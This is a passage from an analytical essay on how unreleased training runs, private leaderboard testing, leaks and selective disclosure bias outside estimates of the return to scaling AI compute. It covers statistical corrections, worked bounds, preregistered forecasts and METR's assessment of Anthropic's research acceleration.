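| Release delay | Little effect; slightly too low if large models wait longest and analysts adjust for release date | Same as for competent training | Late; too slow only while the delay is growing |
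| Best of several attempts, with more attempts at small scales | Too low | Too low | Little effect |
| Best of several attempts, with more attempts for flagships | Too high | Too high | Scores too high if luck decided the winner; too fast only while the number of attempts is growing |

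## How far the bias can be measured or bounded

Nobody has measured how much missing runs distort estimates of the return to scale. The standard statistical corrections need some record of the missing runs, and AI companies don't publish one. Simple arithmetic can show how large the distortion would be under stated assumptions, but measuring it would require a list of every large run, made before anyone knew the results.

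### A publication-bias check on open models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, by Emmy Liu and colleagues, makes the most direct attempt to measure or bound the bias. It analyses 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters to find out how much design choices matter after adjusting for size and data. It also checks whether selective reporting inflated its estimates.

The check, called PET-PEESE, comes from meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many studies. It uses each estimate's standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it. A noisy estimate is more likely to be large by luck, and a large estimate is more likely to get attention. So if researchers report selectively, the reported effects tend to grow with their standard errors. An analyst can fit a line to this relationship and extend it to a standard error of zero, where chance has no influence.

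Suppose three estimates have standard errors of 1, 2 and 3 points, and effects of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their average is 3.5, but the line through them gives a corrected effect of 1.5 at a standard error of zero. PET fits this line against the standard error, while PEESE uses the square of the standard error.

Liu and colleagues applied this to ten design features, with about six accuracy tests for each. The corrected effects were small:

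- Rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode the order of tokens, added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval: 0.9 to 2.2).
- RMSNorm, a way to keep the network's internal signals at a steady size, added 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.8).
- Grouped-query attention, which saves memory, added 3.4 points (0.6 to 6.3).

They describe the remaining effects as near zero, but some are estimated too imprecisely to tell. For learned position embeddings, the estimate is 5.4 points, with an interval from −7.2 to 17.9. For five of the ten features, the effects also varied with their standard errors by more than chance would usually explain. Selective reporting could cause this, but so could a feature that happens to help more on the noisier tests.

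The check can't detect missing models. In an ordinary meta-analysis, each estimate comes from a separate study that could have gone unpublished. Here, all the estimates for a feature come from the same pool of models, so an unreleased model is missing from every test and may leave no pattern among them. Liu and colleagues call variants that nobody trained or reported "inherently unobservable" and correct only for noise in the results they have.

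They also didn't apply the correction to the return to scale, because they adjusted for size and data. Their predictions cover models with up to 100 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Using the same check on the return to scale would require many separate estimates of it, each with a standard error. The 51 scaling papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed might provide some. But the check would then correct for unpublished papers, not for runs that companies didn't disclose.

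### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders have come closer to measuring selective disclosure on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matchups, compared with 57% for a 50-point lead and just under 52% for an 11-point lead.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records of 2 million contests with a sample the researchers collected between January and March 2025, which they used to identify anonymous models that companies were testing privately. They found 43 variants from Meta, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for images, and none from universities. These are minimum counts, because the sample covered only some of the site's leaderboards. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena.

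*The Leaderboard Illusion* could count the attempts but had no scores for the rejected variants, so it estimated the inflation by simulation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator's reply, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a set of technical comments on the simulation, makes the same objection. The width does determine the estimate. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a simulated gain of 50 points implies an assumed standard deviation of about 27 points.

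LMArena puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7* describes a simulation with identical submissions, where the best variant can lead only by luck. If LMArena's figure comes from the same simulation, it leaves out real differences between variants. If their true quality had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would be roughly 40 points better than the average, and new votes would not remove that lead.

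LMArena regards this testing as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, and customers do benefit too. But someone estimating the return to scale would be comparing one company's best of 27 attempts with another company's only attempt.

LMArena also said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes help correct for lucky scores, but the scores of rejected variants remain unpublished. The programmer Simon Willison argued that those scores would help people judge how good companies are at building models. LMArena has them, so it could at least publish how widely each company's variants differed. No third party holds the equivalent results for cancelled pretraining runs.

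### Why a Heckman correction doesn't work yet

Economists often correct for selection with a method that James Heckman developed in the 1970s. They commonly apply it to wages, which can be observed only for people who have jobs. Researchers first use data on people with and without jobs to estimate how likely each person was to be employed. They then use that probability to estimate how far the observed wages differ from what everyone could have earned.

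For AI models, release takes the place of employment and the test score takes the place of the wage. In the terms of the selection model above, the regression becomes:

average released score = a + b·x + ρ·σ·λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the unexplained part of the score and the unexplained part of the release decision. The analyst calculates λ for each model from its estimated chance of release and adds λ to the regression alongside compute.

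However, if the chance of release depends only on compute, so does λ, which is nearly a straight line over much of its range. As the release bar moves from the average score to one and then two standard deviations above it, λ goes from 0.80 to 1.53 to 2.37. This makes the effect of selection hard to separate from the effect of scale in the regression. Separating them requires a variable that changes the chance of release but doesn't affect capability. Two groups of runs with the same compute and true quality could then face different release bars, and the gap between their released scores would show the effect of selection.

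Several events might qualify:

| Event | Effect on release | Connection with capability |
|---|---|---|
| A rival launches a strong model just after training ends | Raises the bar | The company may respond with more post-training |
| Chips for serving customers run short | Makes large models harder to offer | The shortage may also cut experiments and post-training |
| A government restricts a release | Blocks or delays it | Governments mostly worry about the strongest models |
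| New managers take over | They may drop inherited projects | Poor models may be the reason for the change |
| The company prepares to sell shares | Gives it a reason to launch something | It may also rush the training |

The known cases rule out some of these. Meta brought in new leaders partly because Llama 4 had disappointed. The White House asked for a delay to GPT-5.6, which was one of the most capable models of the time. A chip shortage looks more promising, because OpenAI cited limited capacity when it warned that it might withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers. But a company short of chips for customers is usually short of them for research too.

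A rival's launch is the best candidate, since it can't change a network that has already finished pretraining. For example, competitors' reasoning models made Behemoth look outdated. An analyst would have to measure capability before the company had time to respond, perhaps using the loss at the end of pretraining, which companies rarely publish.

The first step of Heckman's selection correction needs records of the missing cases. Labour economists don't know what an unemployed person would have earned, but they know the person exists, and usually their age and schooling. Nobody has a comparable list of unreleased runs. OpenAI never disclosed Arrakis's compute, and the figure for Behemoth is an estimate. Without such a list, an analyst has to assume the exact shape of the score distribution and infer the missing part from the visible part, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

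A company could therefore help a great deal by publishing the date and compute of every large run and whether it released the model. That would be enough for the first step, even without scores for the unreleased models.

### A worked bound

One can calculate how large the bias would be if a given number of runs were missing, although one can't correct for it. Suppose the public sees eight small models that average 54 on some test, and four large ones, trained with ten times the compute, that average 64. The apparent gain is 10 points.

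| Hidden large runs | Average of all large runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 10 |
| Two failures at 54 | 60.7 | 6.7 |
| Two successes at 74 | 67.3 | 13.3 |
| Two failures at 54 and two successes at 74 | 64 | 10 |
| Four failures at 54 | 59 | 5 |
| Four failures at 44 | 54 | 0 |

Hidden runs lower the gain by their share of all large runs, multiplied by how far their average score falls below the visible average. If two hidden runs each scored 54, they would make up a third of the large runs and score 10 points below the visible average, so the gain would fall by 3.3 points. However many runs are hidden, they can eliminate the gain only if they score worse on average than the small models, which were trained with a tenth of the compute.

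The estimated gain depends on how low or high a hidden run could score. If it could score anything from 0 to 100, two hidden runs would leave the true gain anywhere between −11 and 22 points. That range is too wide to be useful, so the analyst has to justify a narrower range of possible scores. An analyst estimating the gain when training works can reasonably exclude runs ruined by bugs, which removes the lowest scores, but an estimate for the average attempt has to include them.

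The size of the bias also depends on how many runs are hidden, and the spending data don't narrow this down much. OpenAI's 2024 budget could have covered at most six to twelve hidden runs the size of GPT-4.5, in addition to the one the public saw. If there were six, and each scored 10 points below the visible run, an apparent gain of 10 points would fall to an average of 1.4 across all seven. The true number of hidden runs must be well below the maximum, but even two would reduce the gain to 3.3.

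In the table, no small runs are hidden. If eight small runs at 44 are missing as well as four large ones at 54, the averages become 49 and 59, and the gain is 10 again.

Chance matters about as much as hidden runs here. If scores at each scale have a standard deviation of 5 points, the apparent gain has a standard error of about 3, which is close to the effect of two hidden runs. An estimate of the return based on only four large models would be poor even if no company had hidden any runs.

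### What a full list makes possible

In medicine, researchers can measure this kind of bias when they know about every attempt. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the ones that go badly. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published.

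The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published in journals, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect was about a third larger in the published trials than in the full data. All twelve drugs still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues used the full data.

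With the complete list of trials, researchers could calculate the bias without assuming anything about the missing ones. They could also separate trials that were never published from trials whose results changed when they were reported. The same distinction applies to AI, where a company can shelve a disappointing model or release it with benchmarks chosen to make it look better.

The one-third figure doesn't apply to scaling. Each drug trial contains its own comparison with a placebo, so hiding the weak trials always exaggerates the average effect. Missing training runs can bias the estimated return to scale upward or downward.

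Committing in advance to publish has a similar effect to a full list. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough that selective publication is probably a major cause.

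A list of AI runs would also have to include the reason for each failure. Lee suggests sorting failures into faulty methods, sound experiments with negative results, and cases where nobody can tell which. A run ruined by a bug belongs in the first group. The second group, which would include a well-executed run that gained little from its compute, is the only one that provides evidence against scaling. Arrakis would go in the third group, because even the people who described its failure couldn't explain it.

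### Forecasts made before a run

A developer can also publish a forecast of a run's results before starting it. Outsiders then know about the run and will notice if no result appears. The forecast also sets the standard for a disappointing result before anyone has a reason to change it.

Marin, an open project that trains language models, has done this at least twice. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with one recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the predicted value. By the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 3.6% at Chinchilla's scale, so an error of 0.2% is about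 a twentieth of the effect that a scaling law is supposed to predict.

In spring 2026 the Marin team also preregistered the loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. This test is more interesting than the first because the model is sparse, like OpenAI's failed Arrakis.

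These results are good evidence that scaling laws can predict loss when a competent team sticks to its recipe. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because a run of 10²³ FLOP uses about 1/380 of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, and perhaps 1/2,000 of GPT-4.5's. Two successes are too few to show how often such forecasts are wrong, and a team could choose to register only the runs it feels confident about. To rule that out, a developer would have to register every run above some size.

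The forecast has to come before the run starts. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that the final loss is generally predictable from about a third of the way through training, so a developer could otherwise wait until that point and register only the runs that were going well. If a developer published the loss curve of a run it had stopped halfway, outsiders could also use this finding to estimate the final loss it would have reached and include the run in their analysis, at least if it had been training normally.

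A company that regards its forecasts as trade secrets could give them to an outside evaluator, who would later report how many came true.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Such an evaluator would need the kind of access Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

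METR was studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how much ten times the compute achieves. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR said may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So even people with inside access can get quite different trends depending on which models they include.

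METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of it. Tadepalli disputes that share. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is R&D compute. He argues that if Anthropic expanded its R&D compute to keep up with its more productive researchers, AI's share falls below half. They disagree about compute for experiments, which, unlike training compute, never appears on a scaling chart.

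Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which an analyst would need to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

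METR compared one public statement with its private counterpart. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was true, but most readers would have imagined a lower number, so in this case the public record understated the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

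In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused to supply the unredacted report and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

A count of large runs would probably be less sensitive than the evidence Anthropic redacted. An evaluator could report how many runs above 10²⁵ FLOP a company started in a year, how many it meant to release and how many it released, without describing any training methods. METR's published findings don't include such a count.

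## What the leaked setbacks suggested and what followed

Outsiders have no count of large runs, so they have often judged scaling by leaks. In late 2024, anonymous employees told reporters that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had fallen short of expectations, and many readers concluded that scaling was reaching its limits. The leaks were mostly accurate about those models, but over the next two years the best public models improved about twice as fast as before. This doesn't show that extra pretraining compute still helps as much as it used to, because developers also changed how they trained and used their models.

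### Leaks as a selected sample

A leak needs an employee with a reason to talk and a reporter who thinks readers will care. Both are easy to find when a famous company's flagship model disappoints. There are few leaks about large runs that go to plan, because the company will announce those models itself, or about cancelled runs that nobody was waiting for. The number of leaked setbacks therefore depends on public expectations as well as on how many runs go badly.

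Bloomberg's November 2024 report that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns relied on few sources. The article, as reprinted by TechCentral, cited two people on OpenAI's Orion, three on Google's next Gemini model and two on Claude 3.5 Opus. Only one person said that Opus had improved less than its size and cost warranted. The Information's report on Orion, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, relied partly on employees who had used or tested the model. Such people can tell whether a model seems better, but they may not know how much compute was used to train it or how its loss compared with the forecast.

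The reports may not be independent either. Bloomberg published a few days after The Information, and some of the same employees may have spoken to both. One story also prompts reporters to ask other companies the same question. Siegler, in *The AI Wall*, found it especially interesting that all of OpenAI's competitors seemed to be hitting the same wall at once, but some of that coincidence could have come from the reporting.

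Leaks also tend to describe unfinished models. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was still post-training Orion, and the company released it three months later.

Executives have the opposite incentive, because they need investors, recruits and customers who are willing to wait. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes Altman's reply to the reports, "There is no wall", which he gave without any data. Amodei was more careful, saying that he saw no evidence of levelling off but that progress could stop at any time. The public thus hears about disappointments from employees and promise from executives, but little about ordinary runs.

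### What the sceptics inferred

Marcus made the sceptics' boldest case in *CONFIRMED*, in November 2024, writing that "scaling is running out". By scaling, he meant improving AI by adding data and compute without fundamentally changing its design. He had argued since 2022 that scale alone would not stop models from making things up. By then, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was saying that more chips no longer brought more intelligence, and The Information's editor was saying that Orion showed GPT models improving more slowly. Marcus expected competitors to end up with similar models and price wars to keep profits low, and he thought the financial bubble might burst.

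The argument had some force because it used testimony from people with a stake in AI's success. But Marcus drew a conclusion about language models in general from one unfinished model and a few remarks. He had reasoned similarly in 2023 in *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?*, which connected the cancellation of Arrakis with Altman's statement that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, and suggested that early tests of a larger model might have disappointed the company. A shortage of chips explains Altman's statement at least as well, because a hundredfold step up from GPT-4 would have needed far more chips than OpenAI had, even at the end of 2023.

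Meta's delay of Behemoth in May 2025 seemed to add a fourth company to the list of those with setbacks, although Behemoth used little more compute than Meta's largest earlier model.

"Diminishing returns" is ambiguous because scaling laws have always predicted shrinking gains. Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* reserves the phrase for results worse than the known laws predict. By that standard, the claim about Opus was the most relevant one in Bloomberg's article, because it compared the model's performance with what was expected for its size. The source didn't explain how that expectation was worked out.

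The claims about Orion were mostly comparisons of its improvement with earlier jumps between models. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, employees said Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. The rest of the run only quadrupled the compute, so anyone who expected each remaining quarter to add as much as the first would have been disappointed even if the scaling law held perfectly. At the average return found by Mertens and colleagues, quadrupling the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 62%.

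### The strongest reply at the time

In December 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dismissed the reports as "noisy leaks" and pointed to companies' spending. Amazon was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion, and Meta was planning a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana, so the people with the best access to internal results were still investing in scale.

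Spending on this scale is better evidence than a slogan, but companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and executives can be wrong. The reply's more important point was that pretraining was only one way to turn compute into capability. Developers could also use it for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and longer reasoning. Patel and colleagues compared this to the mid-2000s, when processor clock speeds stopped rising and manufacturers improved performance by putting several cores on a chip.

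Clock speeds did stall, so someone could accept that comparison and still believe that gains from pretraining were shrinking. Understanding AI made a related point about Opus, writing that the SemiAnalysis account came closer to confirming the press reports than refuting them.

Transformer later attributed the pause in pretraining growth to a chip shortage and the cheaper gains from reasoning methods. OpenAI's former research chief, Bob McGrew, insisted that pretraining wasn't dead. On this view, companies would return to larger pretraining runs once they had more chips and those gains became harder to find.

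### What happened next

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check. On this scale, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published around the end of 2025, most of which are uncertain by several points.

| Company | Best model when the reports appeared | Model in the reports | Best listed model by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
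| OpenAI | o1-mini: 136 | Orion, released as GPT-4.5: 137 | GPT-5.2: 152 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 132 | Probably Gemini 2.0 Pro: 135 | Gemini 3 Pro: 154 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024): 134 | Claude 3.5 Opus: never released | Claude Opus 4.5: 150 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 133 | Llama 4 Behemoth: never released | Llama 4 Maverick: 133 |

The leaked descriptions were largely accurate. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored only 3 points more than a model Google had released nine months earlier. Bloomberg's sources had said that Orion struggled with unfamiliar coding questions, and the model was weak at coding when it was released as GPT-4.5.

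The leaked setbacks were poor forecasts of what followed. About two months after Gemini 2.0 Pro, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144. Within roughly a year of the reports, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each gained between 15 and 22 points. Meta's setback was informative about Meta, which did fall behind for the rest of 2025.

Even the disappointment over Orion depends on which models are compared. Bloomberg's sources said it was a smaller step up from OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. But on the index, GPT-4.5 beat the November 2024 version of GPT-4o by about 7 points, roughly the same margin by which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. OpenAI's further work on Orion may have raised GPT-4.5's score. Still, GPT-4.5 scored about the same as o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released five months earlier, so the employees' disappointment is understandable.

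Progress continued in 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was Astra's, which Epoch AI had by then revised to 169. GPT-6.2 Astra soon drew roughly level with Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

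Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI estimates. A line with that slope, starting from o1-mini's score, reaches about 167 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was about six months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is one data point. Its score is still overwhelming evidence that progress did not halt in 2024, since a halt would have left the best score near 137.

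Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, ironically, the faster trend began in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. The sceptics could hardly have seen the trend then, because only a few models had appeared on it.

One company's failure also has little effect on the best public score when several others are close behind. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Marcus was largely right that competitors would end up close together.

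The index may also make progress look broader than it is. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Given these limits, Marcus's doubts about reliability remain plausible, but his claim that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns does not.

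### Why the later gains don't measure pretraining

OpenAI's models show how easily someone who saw only the rising index could have wrongly credited a larger pretraining run. The company reportedly built o1 on GPT-4o, so the two share the same pretraining. Yet o1 scored 142 on the index, 12 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored only 7 points above that version, although OpenAI had probably trained it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore raised the score more than a much larger pretraining run did.

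Epoch AI's figures support the same conclusion. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the overall trend. This is the best support in the index for the sceptics' narrower claim about pretraining, but it isn't a fair test, because once reasoning worked, developers had less reason to put their best pretrained networks into models that didn't use it.

Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, seemed to contradict the sceptics. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training, and said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "No walls in sight!" His post is good evidence that Google had found large gains in pretraining, but it doesn't measure the return to scale, because Google didn't say how much of the improvement came from extra compute.

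Outsiders disagreed about whether the model was bigger. Tunguz, an investor, wrote that it had one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5, and saw its success as vindicating the scaling laws. If the size was the same, the gain could have come mostly from better data and methods. Kellogg (2025) read Vinyals's post as showing a much larger model. The same thread includes an inference that the model is large, based on its high accuracy on a benchmark. Using that inference to study how accuracy depends on size would be circular.

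Gains from better data can look the same as gains from more compute. In the video about GPT-4.5, quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes, OpenAI's staff expected to accumulate improvements of 10% or 20% in how efficiently models learn from data. Ten improvements of 15% would together raise that efficiency about fourfold. An outsider who didn't know about them would credit the benefit to whatever extra compute the company used at the same time.

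The jump to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raises the same problem. Anthropic fitted one line to its models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that the later line was 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep, depending on the date. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain.

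The size of the jump also varied by field. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests, while Anthropic judged its successor, Mythos 5, to be on the expected trend in automated AI research. Mythos was reportedly a large model, so its results fit the view that scaling still improves models. But without knowing how much compute was used to train it, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much scale contributed.

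In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on AI points out that each company's progress on the index sped up only once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suggests that both accelerations may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic adopting it later. METR instead attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research. If either explanation is right, the later gains are poor evidence that the return to pretraining held steady.

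Grok 4, a released model, provides some evidence for the sceptics. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet it was not markedly better than its rivals. It scored 147 on the index, between Claude Opus 4's 143 and GPT-5's 150. Transformer reports that some observers blame weaker algorithms. Grok 4 shows that compute doesn't guarantee a lead, but we can't tell from it how well a model trained with the same compute and better training methods would have done.

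### How much one leak should change an estimate

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute used to raise a test score by 10 points. An analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that it still does and a 20% chance that the gain has halved to 5. The analyst's expected gain is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points.

In a hypothetical example, five companies each train one large model. If the return to scaling is steady, 40% of the models disappoint because of bugs, poor recipes or inflated hopes. If the return has halved, 80% disappoint. Half of all disappointments leak in both cases, so the chance of a leaked setback at any one company is 20% if the return is steady and 40% if it has halved.

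| What the analyst learns | Chance that the return has halved | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 9.0 |
| A company chosen in advance had a leaked setback | 33% | 8.3 |
| At least one of the five had one | 26% | 8.7 |
| Exactly one of the five had one | 14% | 9.3 |
| Exactly three of the five had one, independently | 53% | 7.4 |

A leaked setback at a company chosen in advance is twice as likely if the return has halved as if it has held steady, so it raises the probability of a halved return from 20% to 33%. But people who follow the news hear about whichever company has trouble. At least one of the five will have a leaked setback 67% of the time if the return is steady and 92% of the time if it has halved. Hearing that some company has had a setback should therefore lower the estimate by only about 0.3 points.

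A single leak is mildly reassuring if the analyst knows that the other four companies also trained large models and that nothing leaked from them, because a halved return to scaling would probably have produced more leaks. But outsiders rarely know how many companies have tried.

Three independent leaks would be much stronger evidence than one, and late 2024 roughly fit that description. But the employees may have been reacting to the same inflated expectations, and the reporters were following one another's stories. If the three leaks count as little more than one, the probability stays closer to 26% than to 53%. The leaks gave sceptics reason to become more doubtful about scaling in November 2024, but did not confirm their doubts.

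Successes should be discounted too. Under these assumptions, the chance that at least one company has a model that doesn't disappoint is 99% if the return is steady and 67% if it has halved. Learning of one such success lowers the chance of a halved return only from 20% to about 15%, so Gemini 3 alone could not prove that the scaling laws still hold.

A more specific leak could move the estimate much further, for example if an employee revealed that a well-run model's loss had badly missed a forecast made before training. If such a miss happens 5% of the time when the return is steady and 50% of the time when it is halved, the leak would raise the probability of a halved return to 71% and lower the estimated gain to 6.4 points. None of the reports from 2024 or 2025 contained a comparison between a model's loss and an earlier forecast.
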